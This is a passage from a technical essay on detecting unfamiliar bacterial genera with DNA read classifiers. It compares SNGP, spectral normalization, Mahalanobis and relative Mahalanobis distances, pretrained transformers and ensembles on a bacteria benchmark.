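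Known bacteria outside the classifier's list would be a reasonable substitute. The bacteria benchmark could test this by using the 60 genera from 2011–2016 as outliers in training and the 60 later ones for the final test. Ren and colleagues excluded methods that train on real outliers from their comparison because their own method doesn't need such outliers. Close relatives would probably be the most useful outliers and also the riskiest. Training a classifier to assign low confidence to *Leclercia* reads could also lower its confidence on *Escherichia* reads from stretches that the two genera share, and those may be the important reads in a hospital sample.

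## Making one network sensitive to distance from its training data

Training on altered reads or hand-picked outliers requires someone to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Another option is to redesign the classifier so that its confidence falls as an input moves away from the training data in any direction. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed such a design, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. SNGP limits how much the hidden layers of an ordinary network can stretch the distances between inputs, and it replaces the last layer with one that becomes less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. A longer 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues adds a test on the bacteria benchmark.

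### Why equal probabilities are the safest guess

The case for SNGP starts from a game between the classifier and nature. The classifier assigns a probability to each class, nature picks the true class, and a scoring rule sets the penalty. Liu and colleagues use the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the assigned probabilities and the truth (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). ECE would not work as a penalty because a classifier that assigned the overall class frequencies to every input would have a perfect ECE, whereas only the true probabilities minimise the expected Brier score.

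The training data show which classes go with which inputs only inside the training domain, so outside it any class could be correct. Softmax gave the earlier read probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. If the read came from the third bacterium, the penalty is 0.976² + 0.018² + 0.993² ≈ 1.94. A classifier that gives each bacterium a probability of one third has a penalty of 0.67 whichever one is correct. Any uneven forecast gives some bacterium less than a third, and the penalty exceeds 0.67 if that bacterium is the correct one.

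The best strategy over all inputs therefore mixes two predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\,P(\text{out})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is what the classifier learned from its training data, and P(in) and P(out) are the probabilities that the input comes from inside or outside the training domain. Suppose a ten-genus classifier gives *Salmonella* a probability of 0.98, but there is a 70% chance that the read comes from outside the training domain. The best probability to report for *Salmonella* is then 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.36. Liu and colleagues prove that this mixture is the only optimal strategy for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

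The proof assumes the worst case, in which the classes have nothing in common and the true class is always as far as possible from the prediction. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has a class for trucks, is shown the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. Favouring "truck" is then more sensible than giving all ten classes equal probability. Equal probabilities would likewise hide the resemblance of *Leclercia* to *Escherichia* and *Salmonella*.

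The game also assumes that the correct label is on the list, which is false for a new genus. The conclusion still holds, because when every label on the list is wrong, the Brier penalty is a constant plus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is smallest when the probabilities are equal.

Liu and colleagues infer from the formula that a good classifier must be able to measure how far an input lies from its training data, a property they call distance awareness. This inference is less rigorous than the proof before it, because the formula requires the probability that an input comes from outside the training domain, and distance is only one way to estimate that. The likelihood ratio is another.

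### Distance from the data and distance from the boundary

A classifier is distance-aware if some summary of its prediction, such as the variance, rises with the input's distance from the training data:

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \text{training data})\big)$$

Here *u* is the uncertainty, *v* is an increasing function, and *d* is the average distance from *x* to the training examples under some suitable measure. The 2020 paper averages squared distances, which can make an empty region count as more familiar than the training examples themselves. If half the training examples sit at 0 on a line and half at 10, a point at 5 gets an average of 25 and a point at 0 gets 50. For ten scattered genera, the distance to the nearest examples would be more useful, and SNGP's last layer in practice responds mostly to nearby examples.

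Ordinary classifiers aren't sensitive to distance from their training data because their confidence depends on distance from the decision boundary, where two classes are equally likely. Suppose a two-class network has one feature, *h*, with training examples at −1 and 1, and its logit is 3*h*. At 1 the logit is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. At 10, far beyond any training example, the logit is 30 and the confidence is practically 1.

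Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two crescents of points on a plane, 500 points per class, and a separate cloud of points left out of training. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks gave the cloud high-confidence predictions because it lay far from the boundary between the classes. With a classical Gaussian process, a statistical model that works directly on the coordinates, confidence fell everywhere away from the crescents. When a deep network had only the new last layer, its confidence still depended partly on distance from the boundary. With both changes, its confidence map looked much like the Gaussian process's.

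Liu and colleagues recommend using distance from the decision boundary to find ambiguous inputs when the data will not shift, and distance from the training data when a shift is likely and the worst case matters.

### Keeping inputs apart in the hidden layers

The last layer receives only the features that the hidden layers produce. If those layers keep only GC content, two bacteria with the same GC content get the same features, and no last layer can separate them. This problem is known as feature collapse, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives it as a reason why distances between features can fail to show that an input is new. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) demonstrates collapse in a small network on the crescents and points out that networks with and without it can perform equally well on test data, so accuracy doesn't reveal it.

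SNGP tries to prevent collapse with a bi-Lipschitz condition, which limits distortion in both directions. If *h*(*x*) is the list of features for input *x*, then for any two inputs

$$L_1\,d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2\,d(x, x')$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower limit stops different inputs from landing on the same features. The upper limit stops a trivial change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

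Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, so that *h*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*). Suppose the corrections for two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs. If every correction pulls the inputs together as hard as it can, a distance of 1 shrinks to 1 − α, and if every correction pushes them apart, it grows to 1 + α. Over *n* blocks, the limits become

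$$L_1 = (1 - \alpha)^n, \qquad L_2 = (1 + \alpha)^n$$

With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, distances can shrink to about a thousandth of their original size or grow 58-fold. This rules out complete collapse but allows large distortions. When α reaches 1, the lower limit is zero, so complete collapse is no longer ruled out.

Spectral normalization enforces the limit. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. After each training step, the software estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen bound *c*, scales down all the layer's weights to bring the norm to *c*. For example, if the norm is 4 and *c* is 0.95, the software multiplies every weight by 0.95/4 ≈ 0.24.

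A tight bound lets each block change its input very little, which lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues recommend the smallest bound that preserves the original network's accuracy. They call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable" because networks usually compress their inputs. They used bounds of 0.95 for sentences, 6 for photographs and 10 for bacterial reads, but the proof does not cover bounds above 1.

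The bacterial network is even further from the theory, so the proof can't explain any effect normalization has on it. The network has one convolutional layer with 2,000 patterns, a pooling layer that keeps only the strongest matches, and a dense layer. Liu and colleagues describe no residual blocks. Without such blocks to add the original input back, spectral normalization sets only an upper limit, which even a layer that turned every read into zeros would satisfy. Pooling also discards the weaker matches, so two reads that differ only in those get identical features.

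### A last layer that loses confidence with distance

A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from the values at known points, giving more weight to those nearby, and it also reports a variance. A kernel determines how much two points have to do with each other. SNGP uses

$$k(h, h') = e^{-\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 / 2}$$

which is 1 for identical features and falls quickly with distance. Suppose nine training reads share the same features and have a target logit of 1. With a standard starting variance of 1 and an equal allowance for noise, the predictions for new reads are as follows.

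| Distance from the training reads | Kernel | Predicted logit | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The predicted logit falls towards zero and the variance rises to its starting value, and both changes reduce confidence.

An exact calculation compares every pair of training examples, so the bacteria benchmark's million training reads would require a table of a trillion kernel values. SNGP avoids this table by using random Fourier features. It multiplies the hidden features by a fixed matrix of random numbers, adds random offsets and takes cosines, which gives 1,024 new features for each read. Multiplying two reads' matching new features and adding the products gives approximately the kernel value. The logit is then a weighted sum of the 1,024 features, and the network learns the weights in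 the usual way.

The variance comes from a Laplace approximation, which treats the uncertainty about the learned weights as a bell curve centred on their best values. The curve's covariance matrix Σ describes how uncertain the weights are and how their errors go together. For two classes,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\,\Phi_i \Phi_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{var}(x) = \Phi(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\Phi(x)$$

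where $\Phi_i$ holds the 1,024 features of training read *i*, $p_i$ is its predicted probability, *I* is the identity matrix and τ sets the certainty before any data arrive. Each training read adds certainty in the direction of its own features, so a new read gets a low variance if many training reads had similar features. The factor $p_i(1 - p_i)$ is 0.25 for an evenly split prediction and 0.0099 for a confidence of 0.99. Ambiguous training reads therefore count about 25 times as much as confidently classified ones. The software builds the matrix during the last pass through the training data, and each later prediction takes a single run of the network.

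The last step uses the variance to reduce the logits before softmax, a calculation known as the mean-field approximation:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\text{var}(x)}}\right)$$

For two classes, softmax can use a single logit that measures the support for one class over the other. A logit of 3 normally gives a probability of 0.953. With a variance of 0.1, the logit is divided by 1.02 and the probability is 0.95. With a variance of 20, the logit is divided by 2.98, which reduces it to 1.01 and the probability to 0.73.

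A familiar read near the boundary, with a logit of 1 and a variance of 0.1, also gets a probability of 0.73. The final probability thus combines ambiguity and unfamiliarity, so a laboratory that wants to tell them apart should record the variance separately.

The kernel amplitude, which scales the variance, strongly affects calibration. Liu and colleagues chose it using held-out examples of known classes, so tuning requires no samples of unknown organisms. They chose 20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for bacteria. If 0.001 enters the formulas as the paper writes them, the variance of a bacterial read is far too small to change its probabilities noticeably. Any gain from the new layer would then have to come from how its logits behave, so it is unclear how much the variance correction contributed on DNA.

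Liu and colleagues also prove that if the hidden layers preserve distance, the predictions approach equal probabilities as an input's distance from the training data goes to infinity. But two 250-letter reads can differ in at most 250 letters, and a read from a relative of a known genus may differ in far fewer, so the proof gives little reason to expect uncertain predictions on near-OOD reads.

### Results on bacteria

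Liu and colleagues trained each model on the ten known genera and tested it on equal numbers of reads from those genera and from the 60 new ones. The results are averages over ten runs. Accuracy and ECE cover only the known genera.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for new genera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.4% | 0.049 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalization only | 85.6% | 0.025 | 0.658 |
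| Gaussian process layer only | 85.2% | 0.041 | 0.654 |
| SNGP (both) | 85.7% | 0.019 | 0.672 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 87.2% | 0.014 | 0.671 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 88.2% | 0.049 | 0.687 |

Normalization alone raised AUROC by 0.018, the new layer alone by 0.014, and the two together by 0.032, the sum of the separate gains, so each part seems to contribute separately. SNGP matched the ensemble of ordinary networks with about a fifth of the computation per read. The 0.001 difference between them is too small to be meaningful, given SNGP's reported spread of 0.011. The ensemble was still more accurate and slightly better calibrated on known genera.

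SNGP improves detection only slightly, and its score of 0.672 is well below the 0.755 that the likelihood ratio reached in Ren and colleagues' tests. However, the likelihood ratio requires two extra networks and does not improve the classifier's own probabilities, whereas SNGP cut ECE by more than half. A laboratory could use both, but if it had to choose one for finding new genera, the likelihood ratio looks better on these figures.

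The ensemble of SNGPs had the best accuracy and AUROC, but its ECE of 0.049 was more than three times that of the plain ensemble and no better than a single ordinary network's. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ECE similarly rose from 0.013 for one SNGP to 0.039 for an ensemble of them. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the members disagree, so an ensemble of well-calibrated members can be underconfident.

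A different kernel amplitude might fix this. Liu and colleagues chose separate amplitudes for their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ensembles, which stayed well calibrated, but list only one each for bacteria and ImageNet. However, an ensemble of SNGPs for sentences also had only one listed amplitude, and its calibration was fine. Either way, recalibrating the finished ensemble on held-out reads would be a sensible precaution.

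Another possible improvement is a different score. All the AUROCs in the table use softmax confidence, which discards the overall level of the logits. On photographs, Liu and colleagues also tried a score that keeps it:

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

For the two reads in the earlier softmax example, with logits (5, 1, 0) and (−5, −9, −10), this gives uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.998. With an SNGP trained on CIFAR-10, the score raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.960 to 0.982. It lowered AUROC slightly on the near-OOD tests, from 0.905 to 0.903 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, and from 0.798 to 0.784 for the reverse. Many of the new genera are near-OOD, so the score may not help much with them either.

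### A global guarantee about letters

Liu and colleagues' argument for SNGP is strongest where good augmentations are scarce, as in genomics. They call spectral normalization's guarantee global because its limits apply to every possible pair of inputs and require no expert knowledge. Augmentation gives a stronger but local guarantee.

Those limits apply to surface distance, such as the number of differing letters, while a doctor cares about biological distance. Liu and colleagues respond that preserving surface distance also partly preserves biological distance. Suppose the ratio of biological to surface distance always lies between *a* and *b*. If a network keeps surface distances within the factors $L_1$ and $L_2$, it keeps biological distances within the looser factors $L_1/b$ and $L_2/a$.

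This argument fits DNA poorly. If the task depends only on the protein, the harmless change in the beta-globin gene makes *a* = 0, which leaves no upper limit. The sickle cell change makes *b* large, which brings the lower limit close to zero. A network that perfectly preserved letter distance would move its features equally far for both changes.

Comparing whole reads letter by letter is just as awkward. Two 250-letter reads from the same genome that start one letter apart cover almost the same stretch of DNA. If the letters were random and equally common, though, the reads would differ at about three-quarters of their positions, or 187. Bacteria in the same family are an estimated 90.1% identical, so matching reads from two genera in one family would differ at about 25 positions. Letter distance therefore puts the shifted read from the same bacterium more than seven times as far away as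 the matching read from a different genus.

A useful read classifier has to ignore such shifts, so it must break the condition SNGP is meant to enforce. The convolutional and pooling layers break it by detecting a pattern anywhere in a stretch of the read. Some collapse is therefore desirable, but spectral normalization does not distinguish it from harmful collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) argues more generally that the bi-Lipschitz condition depends on a fixed measure of distance, which is hard to choose for data with many dimensions.

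### Later tests of the constraint

Other researchers have questioned whether spectral normalization achieves its aim even on images. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) notes that SNGP normalizes only the convolutional layers of image networks and leaves out the batch normalization layers, which rescale the features. In trained networks, these layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, and 95% of the factors measured for individual channels were above 1. The paper limits the stretching in these layers as well.

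*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* argues that a tight upper limit makes collapse worse because it packs the features more closely around their average. Shrinking everything by the same factor doesn't mix up classes, so this objection is weaker when a lower limit also holds. It is stronger for the bacterial network, which has no guaranteed lower limit, and for a kernel that treats features within a fixed distance as similar.

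*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tests the components of these methods separately. It finds that the bi-Lipschitz constraint reduces collapse, but that residual connections account for most of the reduction. The constraint improved OOD detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on more complex ones, and it made predictions on shifted data worse.

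*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) found that normalization had almost no effect on CIFAR-10. An ordinary residual network detected CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUROC of 0.884 both with and without it. For photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.941 with normalization and 0.945 without. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' own results for CIFAR-100, normalization alone moved AUROC from 0.893 to 0.894, while the Gaussian process layer alone raised it to 0.902.

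Spectral normalization helped more with bacteria than with these photographs, and the theory of distance preservation doesn't cover the bacterial network. A simpler explanation is that limiting the weights keeps the network from overfitting. Accuracy and calibration on known genera also improved, as one would expect from a penalty on large weights, and this kind of regularization also helped Ren and colleagues' background model. Comparing spectral normalization with an equally well-tuned weight penalty would test this explanation. Adding residual blocks to the bacterial network would show whether normalization helps more when the theory's conditions hold.

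In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat full ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty. They also rate three single-network relatives of SNGP, including the method from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, as top-tier for OOD detection with little computation. The broader idea of measuring distance within one network therefore has support that doesn't depend on spectral normalization.

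Another approach is to learn a biologically meaningful distance first and then add the Gaussian process. Dorkenwald, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-layered maps of neuropil with segmentation-guided contrastive learning*, did this for electron-microscope images of brain tissue. They trained a network to give similar features to nearby pieces of the same cell and different features to pieces of different cells, which requires an outline of each cell but no cell-type labels. Distances between the features then reflected biological differences, and they applied Gaussian processes to the features to estimate uncertainty.

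Reads from the same genome could be used in place of pieces from the same cell. The source genome of each read is already known, so training would not require guessing which mutations matter. The network would still have to learn that *Leclercia* and *Escherichia* are different despite their similar DNA, and it might not learn from pairs of reads from known genomes which small differences will distinguish a new genus.

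## Measuring distance in learned features, with and without pretraining

SNGP changes how developers build and train a classifier. It takes less work to leave a finished classifier as it is and check whether a new read's features lie near those of the training reads. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction.

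### One centre for each genus

The detector takes its features from the layer just before the logits. It averages the features of each genus's training reads to find that genus's centre, $\mu_k$. It then takes every training read's deviation from its own centre and summarises these deviations in one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a genus and which features vary together. This amounts to fitting a bell-shaped cloud, a Gaussian, to each genus, with the same shape for all of them. A read with features *z* gets the score

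$$\text{score}(z) = \min_k \text{MD}_k(z), \qquad \text{MD}_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z - \mu_k)$$

and the detector flags the read if the score is high. (Strictly, $\text{MD}_k$ is a squared distance.)

Suppose a network has two features and two known genera, centred at (0, 0) and (6, 0). Within each genus, the features are independent, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Reads at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the first centre, but their scores are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, because a deviation of 2 is one standard deviation in the first feature and four in the second. A classifier that separates the genera by the first feature alone would be as confident about the read at (0, 2) as about one at the centre, so the distance can help detect unusual reads that softmax confidence misses.

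In the 2019 benchmark paper, the Mahalanobis detector was barely better than chance at detecting new bacterial genera, with an AUROC of 0.525 compared with 0.634 for softmax confidence. One explanation is that the new genera are interleaved with the known ones on the evolutionary tree, so their features fall among the clusters of known genera. That can't fully explain the result, because later tests on the same genera did much better after changing only the distance formula or the length of training.

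### Subtracting the variation that all genera share

Ren, who also led the benchmark paper, proposed the change of formula with Fort and colleagues in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). They attribute the poor results to features that don't distinguish the known classes. Each such feature adds a random amount to the distance, and a large network has many of them.

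In their simulation, inputs have 1,024 features, and the two known classes differ only in the first. The unknown inputs lie eight standard deviations from the nearest class in that feature, which adds about 64 to the squared distance. But the total from the other 1,023 features varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about 45, so the AUROC is only 0.831.

Relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more Gaussian, with centre $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training reads regardless of genus. It then subtracts the distance to this overall Gaussian:

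$$\text{RMD}_k(z) = \text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

The score is again the smallest value over the genera. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to features instead of letters. The log-density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared distance, so

$$\log p_k(z) - \log p_0(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{RMD}_k(z) + \text{constant}$$

A feature that varies no more between genera than within them adds nearly the same amount to both distances, so it cancels out. In the simulation, AUROC rose to 1.

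The two-feature example shows a drawback of the subtraction. If both genera have the same number of reads, the overall Gaussian is centred at (3, 0) and has variances of 4 + 9 = 13 and 0.25.

| Read's features | Distance to nearest genus | Distance to overall Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the centre of a known genus | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| (0, 2), unusual in the second feature | 16 | 16.69 | −0.69 |
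| (−6, 0), unusual in the first feature | 9 | 6.23 | 2.77 |

With relative distance, the read at (0, 2) gets the same score as a read at the centre of a known genus. This is an improvement if the second feature is noise, but if that feature marks a new genus, the detector will miss the genus. Relative distance relies on new organisms standing out in the features that separate the known ones.

On the bacteria benchmark, AUROC with an ordinary convolutional network rose from 0.531 to 0.690. This gain of nearly 16 points was larger than the gains of 6 points and 1 point on two tests with small photographs. But softmax confidence from the same bacterial network already scored 0.665, so the advantage over the simplest detector was only 2.5 points.

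The AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance also depended on when training stopped. Between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The evolutionary tree was the same throughout, so interleaved genera can't explain the drop.

Overfitting might make unseen reads from the training genera look unfamiliar. By the end of training, the network correctly labelled 99.96% of its training reads. If it packs those reads tightly around their genus centres but scatters unseen reads from the same genera more widely, the estimated covariance Σ is too small and the unseen reads' distances come out too large. Fitting the Gaussians to held-out reads would test this.

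### Pretraining on unlabelled reads

An ordinary classifier learns its features only by training to separate its ten genera. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) first trained a transformer, a network that can relate any position in a read to any other, without labels. They hid 15% of the letters in each read and trained the network to fill them in. It got 48% of the hidden letters right, against 25% for guessing. They then added an output layer for the ten genera and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled reads. They averaged the features over each read's positions to get one list per read.

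Accuracy on known genera rose from 85.9% with a convolutional network to 89.8% with the pretrained transformer. AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.775 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.658 to 0.735 for softmax confidence. Genera more genetically distant from the known ones also tended to be easier to detect with the transformer, whereas with the convolutional network this distance explained none of the variation in Mahalanobis AUROC. But Fort and colleagues don't report results for a transformer trained on bacteria without pretraining, so some of the gain may come from the architecture.

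It is still a weak detector for single reads. At the threshold that catches 95% of reads from new genera, it wrongly flags 68% of reads from known genera, compared with 78% for the convolutional network.

The published AUROCs are confusing to compare:

| Study | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 benchmark paper | Convolutional | 0.525 | – | 0.634 |
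| Fort and colleagues | Convolutional | 0.648 | – | 0.658 |
| Ren, Fort and colleagues | Convolutional | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Fort and colleagues | Pretrained, fine-tuned transformer | 0.775 | – | 0.735 |
| Ren, Fort and colleagues | Pretrained, fine-tuned transformer | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Ren, Fort and colleagues | Pretrained transformer, not fine-tuned | 0.485 | 0.604 | – |

Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in training. Fort and colleagues used the benchmark's tuning data, which include 60 unknown genera, to pick the transformer's best checkpoint separately for each score. Ren, Fort and colleagues used the last checkpoint. They mention that the Mahalanobis AUROC of their fine-tuned transformer peaked at 0.775 early in training, when its test accuracy was only 84.0%, and then fell to 0.559.

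The two papers describe the same training recipe and report the same final accuracy, so the 89.8% accuracy and the 0.775 AUROC probably come from different checkpoints, even though they appear in the same results table. A laboratory that wanted both would have to run two copies of the network, and it would need data from some unknown genera to decide when to save the earlier one.

The convolutional networks may differ for the same reason. They also differ in size, with 1,000 learned patterns in the 2019 network and 2,000 in the one Ren, Fort and colleagues used.

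When the checkpoint was not chosen using unknown genera, the pretrained transformer reached 0.720, and relative distance did no better than softmax confidence. Both fall short of the 0.755 that the likelihood ratio reached in 2019 with much older networks.

### Newer models and ways to embed DNA

Pretrained models have grown much larger since 2021, but size alone may not produce better features. In *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) used features from four genomic language models, without fine-tuning the models, to predict the activity of human regulatory DNA. A convolutional network generally made better predictions from the raw DNA sequence than from the models' features. The exception was a model the researchers had trained themselves.

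Distance detectors need a single summary of each sequence. In a control experiment, Tang and colleagues had a small network predict where proteins bind DNA using only the summary produced by a model called Nucleotide Transformer. For all but one protein, the result was about as good as with the frequencies of adjacent letter pairs. If summaries of bacterial reads are similarly crude, distances between them would largely reflect base composition, which already caused errors in the likelihood detectors.

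This result comes from human sequences and a different task, so it is only suggestive. It fits the last row of the table, where plain Mahalanobis distance was nearly useless on pretrained features of bacterial reads until the model was fine-tuned.

Averaging features across a sequence may be part of the trouble. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy case in which every familiar sequence has one piece with features near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar sequence has pieces near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

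Hofmann and colleagues' method learns which pieces of a sequence to weight more heavily before it measures distance. With a model that summarises news articles, it detected articles from another publisher with an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.690 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. On translation, the average gain was only about 4 points. They tested the method on text and sound, but Fort's transformer also averages over positions, so the method is worth trying on reads.

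Another line of work trains small networks to produce useful distances directly. Çelikkanat, Masegosa and colleagues (2025), in *UncertainGen*, cut each DNA fragment in half and train a network to place the two halves close together and halves of different fragments far apart. That is close to the idea of pairing reads from one genome, and it doesn't even require knowing the genome. Each fragment becomes a Gaussian with its own mean *m* and covariance *S*, and the probability that fragments *i* and *j* belong together is

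$$P_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\,(m_i - m_j)^{\top}(S_i + S_j)^{-1}(m_i - m_j)\right)$$

This is a Mahalanobis distance in which each fragment has its own covariance. With a single feature and means that are 2 apart, the probability is 0.37 if both variances are 0.5 and 0.78 if both are 2. A fragment that could come from several species, such as a gene that bacteria have passed to one another, gets a large variance, so it remains compatible with all of them.

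Çelikkanat and colleagues report that their network beat much larger genomic language models at sorting fragments by genome on six datasets. But the variance measures ambiguity between genomes, so a fragment from a new genus could have a small variance. Flagging such a fragment would require a threshold on its distance from known genomes.

### Whether the model has already seen the unknown species

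A detector's test depends on the unknown genera being unknown to the network, which was only partly true in Fort and colleagues' experiment. They pretrained the network on reads from the ten known genera and, "to boost the performance", on the benchmark's unlabelled tuning data, which include the 60 tuning genera. The test genera are different, so the network hadn't seen them. But it had seen far more bacterial variety than the convolutional network it beat, and the published figures don't show how much that helped.

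The problem gets worse with larger models. The benchmark's genomes were all public by 2018, so if a model has since been trained on a broad collection of bacterial genomes, its training data probably includes some of the test genera. Tang and colleagues note that HyenaDNA was trained only on the human reference genome, while DNABERT2 was trained on the genomes of 850 species. For models like these, a developer can compare the list of training species with the benchmark's. METAGENE-1 has no complete list because it was trained on DNA from wastewater, and nobody knows which organism each read came from.

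For image detectors, part of the gain from pretraining may come from training on labelled examples of the "unknown" classes. Using a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Fort and colleagues raised the best AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 ones to 0.96, from about 0.85. ImageNet-21k includes labelled pictures of dogs, cats and trucks, which are among the classes the detector was supposed to flag as unfamiliar. A transformer pretrained without labels scored 0.888, and one pretrained with labels scored 0.931 when they stopped its fine-tuning at about the same accuracy as the first.

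Contamination can raise or lower a detector's measured performance. A model pretrained on a genus will tend to give reads from that genus a high likelihood, which makes a likelihood detector miss them. A distance detector may benefit, because the model has learned features that separate the genus from its relatives.

In either case, the test now measures whether the detector notices an organism that is missing from the classifier's list but present in public databases, rather than how it handles a new organism. A hospital laboratory with a short list of pathogens faces that problem, probably more often than it encounters a new genus, but the two results should be reported under different names. Testing for new organisms would require keeping later genomes out of pretraining or using only genera first sequenced after the pretraining data were collected.

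### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think that better formulas and larger networks cannot fix this family of methods. A distance detector tests whether an input's features are far from the training features, which is different from testing whether the input comes from a different source.

A network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy was then shown dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. The equivalent for bacteria would be a network that produces the same features for *Leclercia* and *Escherichia*, in which case no formula applied to those features could tell the two apart.

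Even when the necessary features exist, detection depends on which ones the detector uses. With networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the unknown images to pick the most informative directions in feature space, and the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of unknown images made detection worse on others. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to select directions using only the known classes, but for Li and colleagues' transformers it either improved detection negligibly or made it worse.

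Modelling the known classes more accurately doesn't necessarily help either. In one of their examples, known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow the same curve centred on 2. Measuring distance from the true centre of the known inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. Measuring it from a point far to the left describes the known inputs poorly but gives 0.92, because the detector then flags only high values. Choosing that point requires knowing where the unknown inputs lie.

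The argument shows that no such detector can be guaranteed to work, but one may still be useful. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Their objection is also strongest when a classifier has few classes, since telling 1,774 genera apart takes many more features than telling ten apart. They agree that pretraining over many classes generally improves detection.

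Pretraining is the more direct reply to the objection, since a network that has to fill in hidden letters must learn patterns it would not need for predicting genus labels. How well it works as a reply depends on whether the features contain the missing information, which an experiment by Fort and colleagues helps to show. They trained a small network on the transformer's features, using a small number of reads from each of the 60 test genera. AUROC rose from 0.767 to 0.844 with one read per genus and to 0.885 with 100. The features therefore held a good deal of information about the new genera that Mahalanobis distance had not used.

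Fine-tuning on the ten known genera doesn't seem to have destroyed that information. With 100 reads per genus, the small network scored 0.822 on the features from before fine-tuning, lower than on those from after it. So for bacteria, pretraining partly answers the complaint that the features are missing. It does much less to answer the complaint that a detector can't identify which features matter, since plain distance had an AUROC of only 0.559 at the end of training.

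The same is true of images. Li and colleagues found that even with a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, a classifier trained on both known and unknown images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. The best practical detector did even worse, and much of the difference came from irrelevant features.

A few confirmed examples of new organisms could therefore help a laboratory more than a better distance formula. The laboratory could add them easily, because the small network uses the existing features and leaves the classifier unchanged. Outlier exposure is riskier because it retrains the whole classifier. When Li and colleagues did this with photographs, accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. However, the example reads in the bacterial experiment came from the same 60 genera as the test reads, so its AUROC of 0.885 applies only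 to genera already represented in the examples.

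## Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

A distance detector relies on one network's features, so it can miss whatever that network never learned to represent. An alternative is to make several predictions for the same input and treat disagreement as a warning. The training data largely determine the predictions for familiar reads, but those for unfamiliar reads depend partly on random factors. If these factors vary from one prediction to the next, the predictions for unfamiliar reads should vary too.

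### Several predictions for one input

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained separately on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and usually sees the training examples in a different order, so the finished networks differ. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities, and the standard deviation of those probabilities measures how much the members disagree.

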